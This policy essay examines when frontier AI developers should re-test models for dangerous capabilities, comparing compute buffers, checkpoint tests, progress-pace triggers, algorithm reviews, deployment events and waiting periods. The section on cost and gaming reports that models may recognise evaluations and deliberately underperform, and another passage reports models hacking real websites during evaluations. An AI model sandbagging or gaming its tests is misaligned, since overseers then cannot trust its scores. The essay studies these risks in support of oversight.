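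Testing at several checkpoints during training gives a developer more chances to notice a rapid gain, and smaller steps between checkpoints reduce the overshoot. But Anthropic acknowledged that a half-trained model may look weaker than it is, because it has not finished fine-tuning and because performance may not rise evenly with compute during a run. It planned to fine-tune models partway through training and rely on the safety buffer for the remaining uncertainty, so part of the 1.5x slack was already in use before any new technique appeared. Tests during training also cannot detect improvements that people make after training ends.

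Companies may also set their thresholds cautiously, in which case the real distance to harm is longer than the buffer. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it had chosen its critical levels to be conservative, and that it was unclear to what extent reaching one would lead to real-world harm. I think this is the strongest reply to the arithmetic above, because a model could pass a critical level between tests without anyone being able to cause a catastrophe with it.

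But nobody has measured the extra margin, so a developer can't know how much unmeasured progress it would absorb. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all twelve companies less than 25% for how well they define the amount of risk they will accept. Without such a definition, an outsider can't tell a cautious threshold from a loose one. Anthropic also intended in 2023 to remove some of the extra margin. If a test triggered the alarm and the company then found that the buffer was greater than 6x, it would build new tests before it continued training.

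Anthropic later took another cautious approach, treating a model as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise. It expected that this might continue for a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. A developer that strengthens its protections this early is less exposed if it tests late for that threshold. It still has to show that the model is far enough below the next threshold, because the stronger protections needed there may not yet exist.

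### Sudden jumps

The arithmetic depends on ability rising smoothly as effective compute grows. If a dangerous ability appears abruptly, an alarm set at a sixth of the dangerous level may give no warning, because before the jump the model can't do any part of what the test measures.

A task with many steps can produce such a jump even if the underlying skills improve gradually. The simulated corporate attack built by the UK's AI Security Institute has 32 steps. If one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step would have a 3% chance of finishing, and a model with a 98% chance at each step would have a 52% chance. Real attacks allow retries and some steps are much harder than others, so this calculation illustrates the effect but does not describe actual models.

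Widening the compute buffer would not help much if the test measured only complete attacks. The test would have to measure earlier skills, such as success on each step. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the leaders, takes this approach. Under the template, developers look for tasks that the dangerous ability requires and that the model can't do even after a serious effort to elicit them. A model that can't do these tasks very probably lacks the dangerous ability.

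This approach relies on testers identifying the right prerequisites, but a model might reach the same end by a route they did not consider, perhaps with a new kind of scaffold. Anthropic defended its informal forecasts in 2024 by arguing that capabilities were improving smoothly with scale. That argument is also weakest where a new technique changes how a model approaches a task.

### What would determine the right size

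Setting a buffer in units of compute requires knowing how performance on dangerous tasks rises with training compute. METR's template asks developers to measure this, along with how performance changes with elicitation effort. It also asks them to publish two scores for these tasks. If a model scores below the lower one, the developer is confident that it has not reached the threshold. The higher one is the developer's best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score.

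The gap between the two scores is a buffer in points, and the slope of the curve converts it into compute. Suppose the gap is 10 points. If 200 times more compute adds 20 points, as in the mathematics study, the buffer covers a 14x increase in compute. If the same increase adds 40 points, the buffer covers less than one fourfold step. The curve therefore needs to come from dangerous tasks, and from several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. A developer also has to measure the curve again when the recipe changes, because a new method can change the slope.

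A developer could estimate the gains that its measure misses by running its older models again with current tools, prompts and fine-tuning methods. If an old model now does as well as a model with 2x its effective compute did at the time of the original test, the missing gain over that period was about 2x. A record of the errors in the informal forecasts that Anthropic required from October 2024 would also show how much extra margin the company needed.

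The minimum buffer is then the product of three factors:

buffer = m × u × G^(d/12)

Here m is the counted step, u is the uncounted gain that accumulates before the test falls due, G is the yearly growth from all sources, and d is the number of months that testing and the decision take. At the 9x pace, for example, a fourfold step takes 7.6 months. If uncounted post-training enhancements add another 3x a year, as in Anthropic's informal estimate, they add 2x over that time. Total growth is then 27x a year, or 1.3x during a month of testing, so the buffer needed is about 4 × 2 × 1.3, or 10.5x.

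On the same assumptions, Anthropic's original three-month calendar rule would have required a test much sooner, so effective compute would have grown only about 3x by the end of the testing month. Under the six-month rule that replaced it, growth is 6.8x, slightly more than the buffer Anthropic abandoned in the same revision. So in 2023 the three-month rule, not the fourfold step, would have kept ordinary progress within the buffer.

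If every source of progress doubles its pace, the fourfold step needs a buffer of about 14x. The increase is modest because the step still shortens the interval and u stays at 2x. The larger danger is that u rises, because automated research produces mostly uncounted gains. If u reached 5x, the buffer would have to be about 35x, even before allowing for the faster growth during testing that such gains imply. A developer that estimated u from past models would see the rise only in retrospect, so it would have to choose a value above any in its record or test more often than the step requires.

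## Other triggers for re-testing

Since effective compute misses many gains, a developer needs either another sign that a model has changed or a way to limit progress between tests. Companies and researchers have tried or proposed five methods. Three cases help to compare them:

1. **New recipe.** Researchers find a training recipe that needs a fifth of the compute for the same result, and use it in a 90-day run on the same chips that trained the last model.
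2. **New scaffold.** The developer builds a better scaffold for a model it has already tested.
3. **Outside enhancement.** Outsiders build a better scaffold for a model the developer has already released.

Anthropic's old fourfold rule would have required a test on day 72 of the run in the first case, if the company had measured the gain correctly. Effective compute does not change in the other two cases, so only the calendar rule would have required a test, up to six months later.

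### Automated tests on every checkpoint

A developer can run automated tests that take little compute on every checkpoint and start a full evaluation when the scores jump. OpenAI already runs automated tests on every release its framework covers. Testing checkpoints too would reveal a jump during training, whether it came from more compute, a new training method or better data.

The developer has to decide how large a jump in test scores should trigger a full evaluation. Suppose it uses ten tests of 100 questions each, its current model gets half of them right, and the threshold is a 10-point rise on any test. Between two equally capable checkpoints, chance alone would produce such a rise on a given test roughly 8% of the time, so more than half of all comparisons would raise a false alarm. With 400 questions per test, only about 2% of comparisons would. Long tests are easy to build from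 multiple-choice questions but expensive to build from tasks that take an agent many hours.

The choice of test matters too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, with an earlier model, Mythos 5. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI, Anthropic's general capability index, a gap Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. On CoBench, a set of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, the share of problems whose cause the model could find rose from 50.3% to 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. A trigger based on AECI might have missed Model 2, but one based on CoBench would probably have caught it.

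A test also can't show a jump if the previous model had nearly completed it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached this point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) concludes that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

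If the tests are hard enough, this method should detect the new recipe partway through the run. It would miss a new scaffold because no new checkpoint appears, but the developer could fix that by running the same tests whenever its scaffold changes. Someone at the company would have to find and try outside scaffolds.

### The pace of software progress

A developer can also track how fast its methods are improving, instead of how much one model has changed. Tom Davidson proposed this in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought presented as a rough note for discussion. He considers AI very dangerous if it could make a company's software progress, meaning improvement that does not come from more computing power, three times as fast as in 2020–23. Many companies already measure how quickly better algorithms reduce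 the compute that training needs. He wants them to include gains from better prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, and to take the measurement every two months.

Under his proposal, a company would pause development at either of two warning signs, unless it had strong protections in place:

- **Faster progress.** The company makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. Davidson uses such a long period so that a few lucky months won't set off the alarm. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough.
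- **Autonomous research.** AI systems can do many AI research tasks on their own. For example, a company might set ten tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them won't speed up progress much.

The protections include security against well-resourced state attackers, safeguards that stop misaligned AI from corrupting the development of later models, and an outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions.

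The measured pace is slow to reveal a change. If the pace doubles overnight, the company won't see three years' worth of progress in an 18-month period until 18 months later. If the pace triples, which is Davidson's danger level, the delay is nine months, during which the company makes two and a quarter years' worth of progress. The six-month version cuts these delays to six and three months. Davidson added the test of autonomous research because the measured pace would give too little warning of a sudden acceleration.

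METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. At that pace, six months bring 0.95 years' worth of progress, just short of Davidson's trigger. The ends of METR's confidence interval give 0.75 and 1.4 years' worth, so uncertainty in the estimate can determine whether such a rule triggers a re-test. The comparison is rough because METR used benchmark scores and a later baseline than Davidson's.

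Outsiders would have found the change hard to see. As Mowshowitz notes, someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research also involves a doubling of the pace, but crossing it does not normally require a pause. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development, if necessary, only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Otherwise, crossing the threshold leads to stronger security, monitoring and review.

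In the first case, the new recipe is worth about a year and a half of progress if algorithms normally improve threefold a year. That would meet the six-month version of Davidson's trigger if AI very probably found the recipe. Together with 18 months of normal progress, it would fall just short of the three-year version. The developer's own scaffolds count towards the total, but one scaffold may not change the pace enough to matter. The trigger shows only that development has sped up, so the developer would still have to test whether a particular model has become dangerous.

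### Review of new algorithms before training

According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before it incorporates them into training. Monitorability is how easily people or other AI systems can observe what a model is doing and why. A technique that made a model more capable but hid its reasoning might fail such a review even if the model did well on tests of dangerous abilities.

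Of the five methods, this one acts earliest. In the first case, the review would happen before day 1 of the run, while the fourfold rule would wait until day 72. This approach would also suit a company whose AI systems propose new methods faster than it can train full-sized models. But the reviewers would have to judge each new method from small experiments, and some of the most important past innovations showed much larger gains at full scale.

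The review also depends on someone recognising that an advance is significant. If AI systems mostly find small improvements, each could seem too minor to review. Twenty improvements of 8% each multiply to a gain of about 4.7x, enough to trigger the old fourfold rule. A company could keep a running total and review them all when it passes a limit, but it would again have to estimate how the gains combine.

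A review of training methods wouldn't normally cover a new scaffold, which isn't part of training, and it can't cover work by outsiders. It also differs from re-testing because it assesses the method rather than a model's dangerous abilities. For such a review to trigger re-testing, a developer would have to commit to fully evaluating the first model it trains with each significant advance.

### Internal deployment and release

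Many current rules are triggered by events in a model's lifecycle, such as its release. Anthropic's off-cycle analyses are triggered this way, including the one due within 30 days for a riskier internal model.

Model 2 is a useful test of this approach. The Indian Express reports that it finished training in July 2026, and Anthropic published its Risk Report on August 14, so outsiders could read an analysis of an unreleased model within about six weeks of the end of its training. The old fourfold rule might not have covered Model 2. If Mowshowitz is right that it was about a month ahead on the general index, its effective compute had grown by only about 1.2x at the normal pace in Anthropic's example.

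Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before the company uses a model internally. In Mowshowitz's account, this review was much shorter than one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the main people responsible. Most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from older checkpoints. As a precaution, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 internally on a limited basis, in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed the review but doubted that the shorter process should come first if internal use poses the greatest danger.

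Assodigitale's *Anthropic completa Model 2 ma ne limita l'uso ai soli processi interni* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not plan to release it. The company was already using the model for software engineering, data generation and managing AI agents. If a developer runs its most thorough tests only on models it releases publicly, the models that contribute most to AI-driven progress may get the least testing.

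METR reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR had much better access when it reviewed the section on automated research.

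The second review came out on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15, the date the Risk Report applied to. In the meantime, Anthropic finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4. Under Anthropic's policy, formal external reviewers should comment within 30 days of receiving a report. The policy requires a formal external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz reports that it did not request one for the August report.

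Events are useful triggers only if the developer notices them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models hacked real websites during evaluations, and that the company discovered this only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

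In the first case, an event rule would trigger an assessment when the developer started using the new model or released it, but not necessarily during training. Amodei wants a law to require risk assessments earlier as well, each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or deploys one internally.

In the second case, a powerful new scaffold could trigger a test under OpenAI's framework, which covers some agentic systems as well as models. Anthropic's rule compares the risks of internal models and does not mention scaffolds. The third case would wait for the next Risk Report, which need not contain new test results.

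### Speed limits

A company can slow down instead of testing more often, so that less progress happens between tests. In Forethought's version, the company would work out how fast it could safely advance its AI capabilities with its current processes and commit not to go faster. Davidson argues that faster progress requires more frequent tests and quicker outside oversight. Faster progress also leaves less time to discover risks that nobody is testing for, and less time for whistleblowers to report that a company is breaking its own rules.

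Suppose a company limits growth in effective compute to 9x a year. Effective compute could then grow no more than 3x between two tests six months apart, even if automated research would otherwise have produced 9x. The company would still have to measure its progress to know whether it was keeping to the limit. Davidson also allows an exception when a less cautious competitor would pull ahead, and a company could adopt a new policy with a higher limit.

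In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In November he proposed a waiting period that is easier to measure, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Under this proposal, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the period substantially.

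The wait would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and it would give testers time to work. Anthropic once hoped to finish a full assessment in about a month, well within 60 days. But the company's experiment uses a wait of only 14 days, so research could resume with the new model before a full assessment was complete. Mathur reports that during the wait, Anthropic may use a model for security, alignment and safety work if it has cleared that model for internal use.

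The difference between 14 and 60 days is large compared with the time between models. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, about six weeks apart. With a 14-day wait, researchers could use each model for about four weeks before the next one finished training. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, one or two newer models would already exist by the time researchers could use it. This assumes each model is enough of an improvement for the rule to apply.

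Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated the effects with its forecasting model. The group generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The table gives median delays, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
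|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland reports a median modeled delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days from Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pre-training run, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research on algorithms, data and scaffolds continues during such a postponement.

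Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026) is much more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He imagines six more generations of Claude once AI systems are building their own successors. With a 14-day wait for each, the total delay would be 84 days.

Another option Lifland favours is to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. Like a waiting period, such a cap would be measured in units an inspector could in principle check. It would also restrict the experiments that produce new algorithms, but a company could still make faster progress by using its allowance more efficiently.

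### The three cases compared

The table summarises what each method would do.

| Method | New training recipe on the same chips | New scaffold on a tested model | Enhancement by outsiders after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 4x rule, without its calendar rule | Test on day 72, if the developer measures the gain correctly | No test | No test |
| Automated tests on every checkpoint | Test during the run, if the tests have room to show a jump | No test, unless the developer also tests each new scaffold | No test, unless the developer tries the outside scaffold |
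| Pace of software progress | Pause if progress is fast enough for long enough | Counts towards the pace, but one scaffold may not be enough | Not counted, unless the developer measures it |
| Review of algorithmic advances | Review before training, if someone judges the advance significant | Usually no review | No review |
| Internal deployment and release | Assessment before or soon after first use | Possible at OpenAI, unclear at Anthropic | No immediate test |
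| Speed limit | Slows later progress but requires no test | A general limit could apply; a wait for new models would not | No effect |

Four of the five alternatives would trigger a re-test for the new recipe, some sooner than the old rule. They are less reliable for a new scaffold. None of them automatically triggers a re-test when outsiders make an enhancement, because the developer's models, training and plans have not changed. A calendar rule can cover this case even if nobody at the company has noticed the outside work, as long as testers look for the best available scaffolds at each round.

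The methods could work together. Automated tests and reviews of new algorithms would catch changes during development, event rules would catch models before wide use, and a calendar rule would cover whatever the others missed. A waiting period could then keep a new model from being used in research until its tests were complete.

### Cost and gaming

More triggers mean more tests, and a company's best testers are scarce. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but building ones that stay hard enough for new models takes months. The short review of Model 2 shows how a company may shorten its reviews when it needs to assess models often. If Anthropic finished a new internal model every six weeks and each assessment took a month, testers would spend about two-thirds of their time on full assessments.

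Outside reviewers need time as well as access. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access has fallen short because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also asked one of its models to review the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an instance of Mythos 5 searched internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft had misrepresented or left out. It took 24 minutes and began its review by acknowledging the conflict of interest. Such a check is fast enough to repeat for every model, but it can't replace an independent reviewer.

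Developers can also game a rule by choosing easy tests, delaying the determination that starts a 30-day deadline, or splitting one large advance into several small ones. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk assessment that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its own policy.

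AI models could undermine the tests as well. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers realise. A model could then "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, either on instruction or to improve its chances of deployment. This would affect every method that relies on test scores, including Anthropic's later way of measuring effective compute, but not a FLOP count, a date or a review of the training method. That is a reason to keep at least one trigger that does not depend on the model's behaviour.

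### Judgement and fixed numbers

Many of these rules depend on terms with no numerical threshold, such as "significantly more capable" in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, and its lead was small on one measure and large on another. Anthropic analysed the model anyway, but another company could have decided that the same wording did not require an analysis.

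Even people with similar information can disagree. METR's review of the August report did not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the automated-research threshold by July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, wrote after reading its report on Anthropic's acceleration that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

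Amodei defends this flexibility in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that its models were safe enough, and for having no binding provisions on internal deployment in its compliance framework. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that both choices were necessary for flexibility. The argument for flexibility is reasonable, since a fixed multiple can force a company to test harmless changes and ignore dangerous ones. In its policy, Anthropic also says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

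Flexibility is most dangerous when a company is under pressure to release a model. In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to act sensibly if a model is obviously dangerous but below a threshold. If a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects Anthropic to change the threshold or find another way around it. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even then, because commitments are meant to settle the response before anyone has a reason to argue about it.

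A fixed number makes a broken promise easier to see. Anthropic's three-day delay counted as a lapse only because the company had set a three-month limit. A promise to test a model when it becomes significantly more capable has no such limit. But outsiders can check a number only if they can observe what it measures. They could not check the old fourfold rule, because only Anthropic could estimate its effective compute.

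Dates are easier to check, especially for public documents. Anyone can see whether Anthropic publishes its next Risk Report by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. Embedded evaluators could check when a company first used a model for research, and so whether it observed a 14-day wait. A company could also publish scores on a fixed set of tests, specify the scaffold and token budget, and commit to a full evaluation if scores rise by a stated amount. It would have to replace tests as models mastered them, and keep some questions secret to prevent training on them.

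Numbers like these could set a minimum while leaving room for judgement. A company might promise a full evaluation at least every three months, or after a stated rise in test scores if that came first, and let its staff require one sooner but never later. Misjudging a model's progress then could not delay a test past the fixed limit. Amodei does not think voluntary commitments are enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone else, and he wants the law to require safeguards. A legal minimum would also need numbers, or at least an agency with the authority to decide what counts as significant.
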